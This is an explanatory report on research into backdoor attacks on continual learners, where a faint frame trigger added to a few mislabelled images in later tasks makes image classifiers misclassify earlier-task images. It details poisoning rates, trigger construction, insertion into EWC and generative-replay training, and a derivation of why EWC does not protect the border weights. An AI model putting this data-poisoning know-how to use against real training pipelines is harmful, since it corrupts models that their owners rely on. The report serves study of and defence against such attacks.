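# False memories planted in continual learners by nearly invisible backdoor triggers

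## What is a continual learner, and what is a backdoor?

A continual learner is a machine-learning model that learns a sequence of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier tasks. A backdoor is a hidden link between a particular pattern and a wrong answer that an attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally until the pattern appears in its input, and then gives that answer. In three papers between 2020 and 2022, Muhammad Umer and Robi Polikar of Rowan University, joined by Glenn Dawson on the first, planted backdoors in continual learners. They added a few mislabelled images carrying a pattern to the training data for a later task, and the model then misclassified images from an earlier task whenever those images carried the pattern. They called the result a false memory.

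*Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) used a visible pattern against one learning method. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (Umer and Polikar, 2021) made the pattern too faint for people to see and attacked five methods. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) added colour photographs and confined the mislabelled images to one task.

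### Learning in sequence

Ordinary training shuffles all the data together, so a network keeps training on examples of everything it has to learn. If the model's owner later obtains new images and trains it on those alone, it gets worse at what it could do before. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, despite the cost. A good continual learner would make this retraining unnecessary.

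The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of accuracy on an earlier task caused by training on later ones. A network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the current examples. When the examples come only from a new task, training reduces the error on that task, but nothing keeps the error on the old task low. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the effects of these many small adjustments on old tasks would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found instead that small networks forgot drastically after only a little training on new data. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples alternate, so the forgetting isn't due to a lack of capacity.

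Continual learners face a trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge). For example, a network whose parameters never change forgets nothing but cannot learn. Average accuracy across tasks can hide whether a model is failing to keep old knowledge or to learn new knowledge. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a model with 0% accuracy on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as a model with the scores reversed. The papers on false memory therefore report accuracy for each task.

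### Scenarios and benchmark images

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Split MNIST divides the collection into five tasks of two digits each: 0 against 1, 2 against 3, and so on up to 8 against 9. Each digit has roughly 6,000 training images on average, so each task has about 12,000.

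What the model must do with these tasks depends on what it knows at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguished these cases:

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the identity of the task along with the image. Told that an image comes from the second task, it only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning the label set stays the same from task to task while the inputs change, and the model does not learn which task an image comes from. On split MNIST it has to decide whether the digit is the first or the second of its pair, which amounts to telling even digits from odd ones.
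- In class-incremental learning each task brings new classes, and the model must tell apart all classes seen so far. By the end of split MNIST it has to choose among all ten digits, including pairs such as 1 and 7 that never appeared in the same task.

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) defines the same distinction formally. Let X be the inputs, C the tasks and Y the labels within a task. A task-incremental learner needs a function from X × C to Y, and a domain-incremental learner needs one from X to Y. A class-incremental learner needs a function from X to C × Y, so it is the only one that must infer which task an input belongs to.

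Rotated MNIST and permuted MNIST both keep all ten digits in every task. Rotated MNIST turns the images by a different angle for each task, while permuted MNIST rearranges the pixels by a random shuffle that is fixed within a task and changes between tasks. Umer and his co-authors used five tasks in both cases, with rotations of at most 60 degrees. *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) uses twenty tasks and rotations of up to 180 degrees, so two results on "rotated MNIST" may not be comparable.

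In 2022, Umer and Polikar also split each of two colour image collections into five two-class tasks. SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View, and CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten categories such as airplanes, cats and ships.

### Elastic weight consolidation

One family of remedies, regularisation-based methods, penalises changes to parameters that are important for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), a large proportion of studies in the field still include EWC as a baseline.

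When the model finishes a task, the algorithm stores the value of every parameter and gives each one an importance score. During the next task it adds a penalty for every parameter that moves away from its stored value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring, stiffer for the parameters on which the old task depends most. Training then minimises

total loss = loss on the current task + λ · Σᵢ Iᵢ · (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

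where θᵢ is the present value of parameter i, aᵢ its value at the end of the previous task and Iᵢ its importance. The sign Σᵢ means a sum over all parameters. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets the weight of old knowledge against new. Kirkpatrick and colleagues write λ/2 where Umer and his co-authors write λ, a difference of scale only.

In an invented example with λ = 1, moving a parameter of importance 10 by 0.5 adds a penalty of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. The same move in a parameter of importance 0.1 adds only 0.025. Training can therefore fit the new task with little penalty by changing parameters that the old task hardly used, and a large network usually has many of those.

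The importance scores come from squared gradients. A gradient here is the rate at which the model's log-probability for a label changes as one parameter changes. The algorithm computes it for each training image of the finished task, squares it, and averages the squares. It squares before averaging because the gradients on different images largely cancel at the end of training. If two images give +3 and −3, their average is 0, which would make the parameter look irrelevant, while the average of the squares is 9. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the full formula, with the average outside the square. Umer and colleagues shorten it to the squared derivative of the loss.

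Kirkpatrick and colleagues justify the recipe with a probabilistic argument. They treat what the model learned from the first task as a probability distribution over parameter values, and use it as the starting assumption for the second. The true distribution is too complicated to compute, so they replace it with a bell curve centred on the stored values. The averaged squared gradients, which statisticians know as the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, set how narrow the curve is for each parameter. The diagonal form ignores any dependence between parameters, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* calls the most common way of computing it cruder still. The choice of method seems to matter little on MNIST, where van de Ven and Tolias found that it hardly affected their accuracy figures.

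Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Under plain training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as the second began. An equal penalty on every parameter preserved the first task much better but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC preserved the first task while still learning the second. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed the benefit on permuted and rotated MNIST, though EWC was slightly worse at learning new tasks. This drawback grows with λ, and *SLE-FNO* (2026) cautions that a large value can make later tasks slow or difficult to learn.

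The false-memory experiments repeatedly use two variants of EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI). Original EWC adds a separate penalty for each earlier task. Online EWC keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest stored parameter values and weighted by a running sum of importance scores. SI also keeps one penalty, but it accumulates its scores during training, based on how much each parameter's movement reduced the loss.

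### Generative replay

Another remedy, replay, changes the training data rather than constraining the parameters. It mixes examples of earlier tasks into the current data, so that training again resembles training on shuffled data. The simplest version stores old images. Umer and Polikar excluded this version because it breaks the assumption that old data are no longer available, and because stored data can be a privacy risk, for instance in medicine. They instead attacked generative replay, which trains on synthetic samples of earlier tasks alongside the current data.

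Deep generative replay (DGR) uses two networks, a classifier and a generator. In these experiments the generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn random numbers into images resembling its training data. After both networks have learned the first task of split MNIST, a saved copy of the generator produces synthetic 0s and 1s for use in the second task, and a saved copy of the classifier labels each with its most likely class. Both networks then train on these synthetic images together with the real 2s and 3s, so the generator can produce all four digits for the third task.

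The two sources of data enter the loss with different weights:

total loss = (1/T) · loss on current data + (1 − 1/T) · loss on replayed data

T is the number of tasks so far, including the current one. At the second task, the current and replayed data have equal weight. At the fifth, the current data get one fifth of the weight and the replayed data get four fifths, so each of the five tasks has the same nominal weight (calculated from the formula).

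DGR with distillation differs from plain DGR only in how it labels the synthetic images. Instead of a single class, it uses soft labels, which are the probabilities that the saved classifier assigns to every class. A poorly formed synthetic 4 might be labeled 80% 4 and 17% 9, with 3% spread over other digits (invented figures), and the new classifier trains to reproduce all of these probabilities. Soft labels preserve more of what the old classifier had learned, for example that some 4s look like 9s. Like the single-class labels of plain DGR, they also preserve the old classifier's mistakes.

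Van de Ven and Tolias compared these methods in 2019, using small networks with two hidden layers and averaging over twenty runs. The table shows each method's average test accuracy (%) across all tasks, with no attack.

| Method | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Permuted MNIST, domain-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.21 | 19.90 | 78.51 |
| EWC | 63.95 | 20.01 | 94.31 |
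| Online EWC | 64.32 | 19.96 | 94.42 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 65.36 | 19.99 | 95.33 |
| DGR | 95.72 | 90.79 | 95.09 |
| DGR with distillation | 96.83 | 91.79 | 97.35 |
| All data so far together | 98.42 | 97.94 | 97.59 |

A class-incremental score of 20% is about what a network would get if it recognised only the two digits of the last task. EWC and related methods provide almost no benefit in that setting. When the model is told which task each input belongs to, however, EWC reaches 98.64% on split MNIST.

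These differences determined which attacks were worth trying, since an attack on a model that already fails would demonstrate nothing. Umer and colleagues attacked EWC in 2020 on permuted and split MNIST in the task-incremental setting. The two later papers omit that setting as unrealistic and report attacks on EWC, online EWC and SI only on rotated MNIST with a fixed label set. Generative replay is also limited, because photographs are harder to synthesise than MNIST digits. Umer and Polikar note that it fails on the class-incremental versions of split SVHN and split CIFAR-10 even without an attacker, so they attacked those datasets only in the domain-incremental form.

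### Backdoors

In 2017 Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets*, the usual starting point for work on backdoors in neural networks. They were concerned about the supply chain for models. Someone who gets a network from another party, or pays another party to train it, may receive one that passes every ordinary test but contains a hidden fault.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker chooses a trigger, the pattern that will activate it, and a false label, the wrong answer the model should give when the trigger appears. The attacker then adds the trigger to a small share of the training images and gives them the false label. These altered images are called poisoned samples. Suppose the false label is 0 and the poisoned samples are 3s, 5s and 7s with a small mark in the corner. These images show different digits but share the mark, so training can reduce the error on them by linking the mark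 to the label 0. The clean images, which are far more numerous, keep the model accurate on ordinary digits.

The finished model classifies an unmarked 5 as a 5 and a marked 5 as a 0. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the false label, counting only inputs that truly belong to another class. A developer who checks only clean accuracy is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

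Security researchers distinguish poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, from evasion, in which the attacker manipulates an input to a trained model. Ordinary poisoning aims to make a model worse in general, while ordinary evasion exploits weaknesses the model already has, often with a disturbance computed from its parameters. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first creates a weakness by poisoning the training data, then exploits it at test time by adding the trigger to an input. Umer and Polikar (2021) therefore described backdoor attacks as a "hybrid poisoning-evasion scenario".

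In an ordinary backdoor attack, the training and test images come from the same source. With a continual learner, they can come from different tasks. For example, the attacker may poison samples in the fifth task to make the model misclassify images from the first, which is called the target task. A false memory is a backdoor that works on inputs from this earlier task, which the model had learned to classify correctly.

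### What the attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and controls. In the three papers, the attacker can alter a small part of the training data, including labels, in one or more tasks after the target task, and can later add the trigger to test inputs. The target task's own training data stay clean. The attacker cannot see or change the model's parameters. Umer and colleagues describe earlier backdoor research as assuming access to parameters as well as data, an assumption they call "rather unrealistic".

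Access to data alone is a weaker requirement, and a plausible one wherever a model keeps learning from material that outsiders can contribute to. For the attacks on generative replay, however, Umer and Polikar still assumed in 2021 that the attacker knows the model uses replay and has some images of the target task. Anyone can get these images if they come from a public collection such as MNIST, but private data is much harder to get, since the attacker would need examples that the continual learner itself no longer has.

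## What does "false memory" mean for a neural network?

The term comes from psychology, where it is closely tied to the misinformation effect. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (2005), a review of thirty years of research, defines this effect as impaired memory of the past after exposure to misleading information. In a typical experiment, people see slides that include a man with a hammer and later receive information that mentions a screwdriver. When tested, many choose the screwdriver as the tool they saw.

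Umer and colleagues applied the term to continual learners in 2020. They compared the attacker to someone who keeps feeding a victim a false version of events until the victim accepts it. They conceded that it may be unreasonable to attribute psychological properties to neural networks, but considered the parallel important.

On false memory in people, all three papers on continual learners cite *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?* (Nichols and Loftus, 2019). That study put many participants through three procedures: a misinformation task, a list-learning task in which people tend to recall words that were never on the list, and an exercise in which imagining an event makes people surer that it happened. Susceptibility in one procedure mostly did not predict susceptibility in another, although there were a few small positive correlations. "False memory" may therefore cover several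 distinct phenomena in people. The analogy with continual learners draws only on the misinformation task.

### An exact definition

Let x be an image from the target task and y its correct label. Let x′ be the same image with the trigger added, and y′ the false label. Umer and Polikar (2022) require two things of the finished model f:

f(x) ≈ y and f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

The sign ≈ allows for the model's usual errors on clean images.

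The target task's own training data must also have been clean. In 2021 Umer and Polikar ruled out poisoning that data because the attack would certainly work and could be easy to detect.

The definition concerns only the labels the model gives. A witness who misremembers a hammer is wrong about a particular event, but the classifiers in these experiments have no comparable recollection of seeing a particular 7 during training. They have learned a rule for turning images into labels, and they "remember" a task if the rule still works on new images from it.

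### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

In both cases, the correct information comes first and an outsider later supplies misleading material. The person sees the hammer and later hears about a screwdriver, while the model learns the first task correctly and is trained on poisoned samples in a later task.

The analogy fits the content of that material less consistently. In the experiment, the mention of a screwdriver is a false claim about the tool that the person saw. The attack on generative replay is similar, because the attacker takes images from the target task, adds the trigger and the false label, and inserts them into a later task. Against regularisation-based methods, however, the attacker poisons images from the later task. These contain no false information about the target task's images, only a false link between a pattern and a label, which then carries over to the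 target task.

The larger difference is that a model with a false memory gives the wrong answer only when the trigger is present, while a misled witness gives it when asked an ordinary question about the tool. The trigger overrides the model's old knowledge without erasing it.

### The dispute over the original memory

Psychologists have also argued over whether people's original memories survive misinformation. Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, distinguish the memory trace stored in the mind from what the person tells the experimenter. Misinformation plainly changes what people report. Under the destructive updating hypothesis, it does so by altering the stored trace. Under the coexistence hypothesis, the old trace survives but the person can no longer reach it. According to Loftus and Hoffman (1989), the idea of alteration bothered people because textbooks taught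 that stored memories are permanent.

In 1985 Michael McCloskey, who later described catastrophic forgetting with Cohen, and Maria Zaragoza argued that misinformation does not affect the original trace. Some participants may never have taken in the hammer, so the screwdriver fills a gap. Others may remember both tools but trust the experimenter more than themselves. The usual test, in which people choose between the hammer and the screwdriver, cannot separate these cases from real damage. McCloskey and Zaragoza instead offered the hammer and a tool that nobody had shown or mentioned, such as a wrench. If misinformation had weakened the memory of the hammer, misled participants should have chosen the wrench more often than the others did, but they did not.

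Loftus and colleagues replied that the new test was too insensitive, because people who remember nothing still get a two-option question right half the time. They cited an undergraduate thesis by William Benzing, who repeated the procedure but had participants spread probability points over several options. Someone fairly sure of the hammer might give it 70 points and three other tools 10 each. Misled participants did worse on this test, but the effect was much smaller than with the usual choice between hammer and screwdriver, so the result partly supported both sides.

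Their other evidence came from blended answers in earlier experiments by Loftus. People saw slides of a green car driving past an accident and were later told the car was blue. When they had to pick its colour from thirty strips, some chose a bluish green that matched neither the slides nor the misinformation. Loftus and colleagues took this as a sign that the two sources had merged in memory. They admitted that participants might have remembered both colours and chosen a compromise, and that nobody could ever rule out an intact but inaccessible trace.

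Experimenters can at least check whether a neural network's old ability is still usable, by testing the network on target-task images without the trigger. Umer and colleagues did this for EWC with a visible trigger. On permuted MNIST, clean accuracy on the first task was 97.79% without an attack and 97.97% after they poisoned all four later tasks. The largest fall in any of their experiments was from 98.11% to 96.36%, on split MNIST with only the last task poisoned. This resembles the coexistence hypothesis, except that the old knowledge remains accessible when the trigger is absent.

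The evidence for the faint trigger is less direct. In the 2021 and 2022 papers, Umer and Polikar report the poisoned model's accuracy on its first task only for tests where every image outside class 0, the class of the false label, carries the trigger. On rotated MNIST this accuracy is about 10%, because the model gets the untouched 0s right and nearly everything else wrong. A model that had completely lost the first task and labeled every image from that task 0 would also score about 10%. Such a loss is unlikely, since clean accuracy on the other four rotations hardly changed, but a test on clean images from the first task would have ruled it out.

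### Why "targeted forgetting" is a misleading name

Umer and colleagues treat "false memory" and "targeted forgetting" as equivalent. They measured forgetting by putting the trigger on 10%, 25% or 50% of the first task's test images, and concluded that the attacker can control how much the model forgets.

An attacker can lower this measure by putting the trigger on more test images, without changing anything the model has learned. Suppose a model classifies 98% of clean images correctly and every triggered image wrongly. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 98% = 88.2% when 10% of the test images carry the trigger, and 49% when half of them do.

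Ordinary tests on old tasks would reveal forgetting in the usual sense, because it would lower clean accuracy, but they would miss a false memory.

### An attack that does cause forgetting

*Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting* (Kang, Shi and Zhang, 2023) describes an attack that lowers clean accuracy on earlier tasks, and presents it as the first poisoning attack to promote catastrophic forgetting in continual learning. That claim is defensible even though the title of the 2020 paper also refers to forgetting, because the 2020 attack left clean accuracy nearly intact.

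This attacker also adds triggers and wrong labels to training images, but only to images from the task that the model is meant to forget. The attacker cannot see the victim model's parameters or replayed images, so it trains substitute models to prepare the poisoned samples. The attack then proceeds in two stages.

While the model is learning the poisoned task, it seems normal because the poisoned samples plant an ordinary backdoor, which is inactive on clean images. On split MNIST, clean accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%. Giving a quarter of the images wrong labels without adding a trigger lowered accuracy on the current task to below 20% from the second task onward, which a developer would notice at once.

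The damage occurs when the model learns its next task. The original images are gone by then, so a generator trained on the poisoned data supplies synthetic ones. If the generator loses the trigger but keeps the wrong label, the next classifier trains on images that look like unmarked 0s but are labeled 1. It then makes mistakes on clean images, without the attacker having to alter any test image. If the generator reproduced both the trigger and the wrong label, the next classifier would instead learn the same backdoor and remain accurate on clean images.

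Kang and colleagues call this loss of the trigger the trigger-discarding property of generative models. The loss depends on the kind of trigger. Their generators easily reproduced a fixed white square and coloured shapes placed at random positions. They did not capture an input-aware trigger well, which is a pattern that a separate network computes from each image. Kang and colleagues suggest that a generator of limited capacity needs far more examples to learn how such a pattern depends on the image, but they offer no proof and leave the theory to future work.

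Two experiments on split MNIST support the explanation. In the first, Kang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised the triggers with 97% accuracy, then ran the detectors on synthetic images. With the fixed square, the share of synthetic images carrying the trigger nearly matched the share in the training data. With the input-aware trigger, 90% of the training images carried it but only 40% of the synthetic ones did. In the second experiment, they trained a new classifier on synthetic images and tested it on images containing the triggers. The attack success rate was 100% for the fixed square but zero for the input-aware trigger, so the input-aware backdoor had not passed through the generator.

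The effect on clean accuracy was large:

- On split MNIST, with a quarter of the images mislabelled, accuracy on past tasks fell to around 25%, with some fluctuation. Without the attack, replay had kept it high.
- On split CIFAR-10, accuracy on past tasks fell to 0%, which cancelled the whole benefit of replay.
- In a sequence of two tasks, first classifying clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and then MNIST digits, accuracy on the clothing fell from 93% to 17%. It settled at 66% with clean replay and fell to 14% with no replay at all.

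Smaller doses gave less consistent results. With 15% of the split MNIST images mislabelled, accuracy on past tasks fell to 30%, but with 5% it stayed above 70%. In another experiment at 5%, where the attacker's substitute classifier had a different design from the victim's, it fell to 35%. Kang and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell further with this mismatch, which one would expect to weaken the attack. In the founding papers, planting false memories took only 1% of a task's training data. These doses come from experiments with different models and methods, but it is plausible that teaching a network one exception tied to a trigger takes less poisoned data than ruining its accuracy on a whole task.

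Wrong labels may not account for all of the damage. Kang and colleagues checked the synthetic images with a classifier trained on clean MNIST and found that 24% did not match their labels. Since the other 76% did match, it is not obvious why accuracy should fall as low as 25%. They add that the poisoning also degrades the images. The generator often produces another digit when it should produce a 1, and the lost triggers tend to turn into noise.

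The psychologists' idea of destructive updating fits this attack better than it fits false memories in people, because the generator is the system's only record of its old tasks and that record is now wrong. The timing fits less well, since the poison arrives during the original learning and only its effects come later.

### Adversarial examples

A false memory can also resemble an adversarial example, the slightly altered input used in ordinary evasion attacks. In both, a change too faint for people to see produces the wrong label. But the trigger in the false-memory experiments is a simple frame chosen in advance, and it works because the model learned to link it to the false label.

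Showing test images with the trigger to a model that had never seen poisoned samples would directly confirm this. The three papers do not report that control. An unpoisoned model would very probably ignore such a slight frame, but the comparison would show how much of the effect comes from training.

| | When the attacker acts | Clean accuracy on the earlier task | Is a trigger needed at test time? |
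|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | No attacker | Falls as the model learns later tasks | No |
| Induced forgetting (Kang and colleagues) | While the model learns the task it will later forget | High at first, then falls once the model moves on | No |
| False memory | During a later task, and again at test time | Barely changes where measured | Yes |
| Adversarial example | At test time only | Unchanged | No planted trigger, but the attacker must alter the input |

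## How does a nearly invisible trigger enter through a later task?

The faint trigger in the 2021 and 2022 papers is a rectangular frame around the edge of the image. Poisoned samples with this frame enter a later task in one of two ways, depending on whether the model uses a penalty or replay to preserve old knowledge.

### The frame

A program reads each pixel of an MNIST image as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Most pixels near the edge are black, so Umer and Polikar put the trigger there. The frame is five pixels wide and raises the black pixels under it from 0 to 0.03:

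x′ = x + r

Here x is the clean image, and r is an image of the same size with 0.03 in the frame and 0 elsewhere. Every marked image gets the same r, in training and at test time.

Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so 0.03 is about 8 levels. Though faint, the five-pixel frame covers 460 of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, or 59% (calculated from the dimensions), leaving an 18-by-18 square in the middle. The visible trigger that Umer and colleagues used in 2020 was a grey square of nine pixels in the lower right corner.

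Photographs have no black margin, and Umer and Polikar note that even slight changes to coloured pixels are easy to see. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 they therefore copy the image, set a frame in the copy to 1, and add the copy to the original at a low weight ε (epsilon):

x′ = x + ε · r

They describe the result as imperceptible at ε = 0.01 and show a visible version at ε = 0.1. A pixel in the frame brightens by about 2.5 of 255 levels in the first case and about 25 in the second (calculated). Since r now contains the rest of the photograph, the whole picture brightens slightly. At ε = 0.01, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.51 in the frame and 0.505 elsewhere, so the frame is only 0.005 brighter than its surroundings, half of ε.

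Other researchers had already hidden triggers by warping images slightly or by steganography, which conceals data in pixel values. Umer and Polikar considered those methods complicated and presented the frame as a simpler alternative.

### Can people see it?

In 2021 Umer and Polikar stated that the human eye cannot perceive the change, citing a founding work on perception that Gustav Fechner published in 1860. The only other evidence in either paper is sample images. Neither paper reports a test in which people tried to tell marked images from clean ones.

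The claim is plausible for a casual look at MNIST. By the sRGB formula, a pixel at 0.03 on a standard screen gives off about 0.23% as much light as a white one, and reflections in a lit room can easily hide that. But Fechner's work doesn't settle the question, because his best-known law holds that perceived brightness grows with the logarithm of the light. That makes a given step easier to notice on a dark background than on a bright one, and this frame lies on black. Someone with a good screen in a dark room might well see it.

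A faint frame also doesn't hide the wrong label. A poisoned 7 still looks like a 7 but is labelled 0. If 1% of the images are poisoned, someone who checks 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one (calculated). They would notice the wrong label but not the frame, and might blame careless labelling.

### How faint changes add up

The network that Umer and colleagues used in 2020 has two hidden layers of 400 units each between the image and the output. Every unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. The unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

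The frame changes 460 pixels by only 0.03 each, but all in the same direction, so the total change is 460 × 0.03 = 13.8. A nine-pixel square would contribute at most 9, even if it were pure white.

The effect on a unit depends on its weights. Suppose the weights on the frame's pixels are typically 0.02 in size (an invented figure). If their signs are random, most of the products cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.013. If they are all positive, it changes by 0.276, about 21 times as much. A model never trained on the frame is probably close to the first case. Poisoned samples push the weights of some units in the same direction, and if each of these weights rises by 0.1, the frame adds 1.38 to the unit's sum.

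*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain why ordinary evasion attacks work. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount, the effect on a weighted sum can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so with enough inputs the output changes a lot. In an evasion attack, the attacker chooses changes that suit the existing weights, while a backdoor attack relies on training to make the weights respond to the trigger pattern.

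Critics of this account of evasion attacks object that it assumes the whole network behaves like a single weighted sum near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, and that the network computes a different weighted sum in each. The sums in the first layer are still exact, because no unit has yet switched on or off. But the 1.38 isn't enough to predict the final label, which depends on what the later layers do with it.

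### Poisoning a regularisation-based method

For EWC, online EWC and SI, the attacker takes a random 1% of the current task's training images, excluding class 0. The attacker adds the frame to these images, changes their labels to 0 and appends the results to the training data. In the rotated MNIST experiments, this is about 600 images for a task of 60,000. In 2021, Umer and Polikar did this in all four tasks after the first, and in 2022 they did it only in the last task.

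The loss keeps its form, and only the data in its first term change:

total loss = loss on (current data + poisoned samples) + λ · Σᵢ Iᵢ · (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

The attacker has no access to the penalty, and training treats the poisoned samples like any other data.

Each training step uses a small random batch of images. Van de Ven and Tolias used batches of 128. If Umer and Polikar kept that size, a batch would contain 1.3 poisoned samples on average at this rate of poisoning. Suppose the model is training on the last task of rotated MNIST and already recognises clean digits at the new angle, and one poisoned sample in the batch is a 7 that carries the trigger and is labelled 0.

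The model gives this image a probability of 98% for 7 and 0.1% for 0 (invented figures). Under the usual classification loss, the push on each output score equals the gap between the model's probability and the label. For a clean 7, the push on the score for 7 is 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. For the marked 7, which is labelled 0, the push on the score for 0 is 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, about fifty times as large. If every clean image in the batch resembles that clean 7, the 1% of images that are poisoned supply about a third of the total push towards the labels. This imbalance lasts until the model has learned the poisoned samples, and it helps explain why so few are enough.

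Training then passes the push back to the weights. For a weight in the first layer the rule is short:

gradient of the weight = gradient at the unit × value of the pixel

The step therefore changes the weights on every lit pixel of the marked 7, in both the digit's strokes and the frame. The changes on the strokes make the model more likely to classify a 7 as a 0. Clean 7s in later batches push those weights back, but their borders are black, so they don't change the weights under the frame. Marked 3s and 5s in other batches move the frame's weights further in the same direction.

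The clean originals help the model learn the trigger. According to the 2021 pseudocode, the attacker appends marked copies to the data, so the original 7 stays there with its correct label. The two images differ only in the frame, so the model can fit both labels only by using the frame.

Plain gradient descent would probably learn such a faint pattern slowly. The step for each weight is proportional to the pixel's value of 0.03, and the pixel multiplies the result by 0.03 again when the unit computes its sum. Over the whole frame this gives 460 × 0.03² = 0.41, compared with 9 for a white square of nine pixels. Van de Ven and Tolias, whose implementation Umer and colleagues used in 2020, trained with Adam instead. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which largely removes one of the two factors of 0.03 and makes the comparison 13.8 against 9.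 If Umer and Polikar kept Adam for the later papers, the faint frame may have been about as easy to learn as the white square, though this rough calculation considers only the first layer.

The trigger also has to work on images from another task. Umer and Polikar attribute its success there to how closely the tasks resemble each other. All five tasks of rotated MNIST share the same ten labels, so a link between the frame and the label 0 has the same meaning in each. The frame also falls on the same pixels whatever the angle of the digit, so it adds the same input to the first-layer units whether a 7 is upright or rotated.

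### Poisoning generative replay

Against generative replay, the attacker takes a random 1% of the target task's images, adds the frame and the false label, and puts them into the data for a later task. For example, in split MNIST with a fixed label set, the model may be learning to tell 8s from 9s as its fifth task. The attacker adds framed 1s to that task's data, with the label that means "first digit of the pair".

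The poisoned samples enter the part of the loss that covers current data:

total loss = (1/T) · loss on (current data + poisoned samples) + (1 − 1/T) · loss on replayed data

The same formula holds for DGR with distillation.

At the fifth task, the current data have one fifth of the weight, so poisoning 1% of them gives the poisoned samples only about 0.2% of the total (calculated). Van de Ven and Tolias trained on 128 current and 128 replayed images at each step. If the generator produces the eight earlier digits equally often, about 16 of the replayed images are clean 1s, each with four times the weight of a current image. Their combined weight is about fifty times that of the one or so marked 1s in the batch. But the model already classifies clean 1s correctly, so they change its parameters little, while a marked 1 changes them much more until the model gives it the false label.

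In 2021 Umer and Polikar attacked EWC by marking images of the later task, but against replay they marked images of the target task instead. Replay keeps presenting clean, correctly labelled images of the target task, which they regard as a built-in defence against an attacker who doesn't know about the replay. Adding marked images of the same task lets the attacker counter the replayed images directly.

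The reasoning is plausible, but the replayed 1s do not contradict the link between the frame and the false label, because they have no frame. They instead keep the link between the shape of a 1 and its correct label strong. If the attacker marked only 9s, the model could learn to give the false label to a 9 with a frame, but nothing in training would determine how it labels a 1 with a frame, so it might still label that 1 correctly. If the attacker marks 1s, the model can fit their labels only by giving the frame more weight than the shape. Neither of the two papers reports an attack on replay with marked images of the later task, so it is unknown how much the choice of images to mark matters.

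It also makes the poisoned samples easier to notice. Umer and Polikar argue that the marked images can go unnoticed among the many clean target-task images that replay generates, which is true of the mixture the model trains on. But a developer who inspects the incoming data before replay adds anything would find 1s among the 8s and 9s. In the class-incremental version, the labels would be out of place too, because a task that introduces 8 and 9 would contain images labelled 0.

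When the attacker poisons several tasks in a row, the generator in the 2021 pseudocode also trains on the marked images, along with the current data. It may then produce synthetic 1s with a frame. The saved classifier, which already contains the backdoor, would give them the false label and so pass on the link between the frame and that label. If the generator drops the frame, the saved classifier receives an ordinary 1 and most likely labels it correctly. The papers do not report whether the synthetic images carried the frame. The question doesn't arise in the 2022 experiments, because no task follows the poisoned one.

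### Why EWC may leave the border unprotected

A derivation from the formulas suggests that EWC's penalty hardly resists the backdoor in the first layer on MNIST. The derivation is original to this report, and none of the three papers tests it.

Let w be the weight that connects pixel p to a first-layer unit, and let δ (delta) be the gradient at that unit. By the rule above, the gradient of w on one image is δ · p. EWC's importance score is therefore:

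importance of w = average of (δ · p)²

If the pixel is black in every image, p is always 0. The weight's importance is then also 0, because changing a weight that always multiplies zero cannot change the model's output.

The weight gets a score of zero however the developer computes the scores. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* compares five procedures, which differ in how many images they use, which labels they consider and whether they square gradients one image at a time. All five start from the same gradients, which are zero here. Online EWC and SI also give the weight a score of zero, since moving it does not change the loss.

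The penalty for moving w is therefore λ · 0 · (w − a)² = 0, however large the developer makes λ. In the example above, the weights under the frame rose by 0.1 each and added 1.38 to a unit's sum on marked images. If the border is entirely black in clean images, that change adds nothing to the penalty and does not affect clean accuracy, so EWC does not prevent the network from learning the frame.

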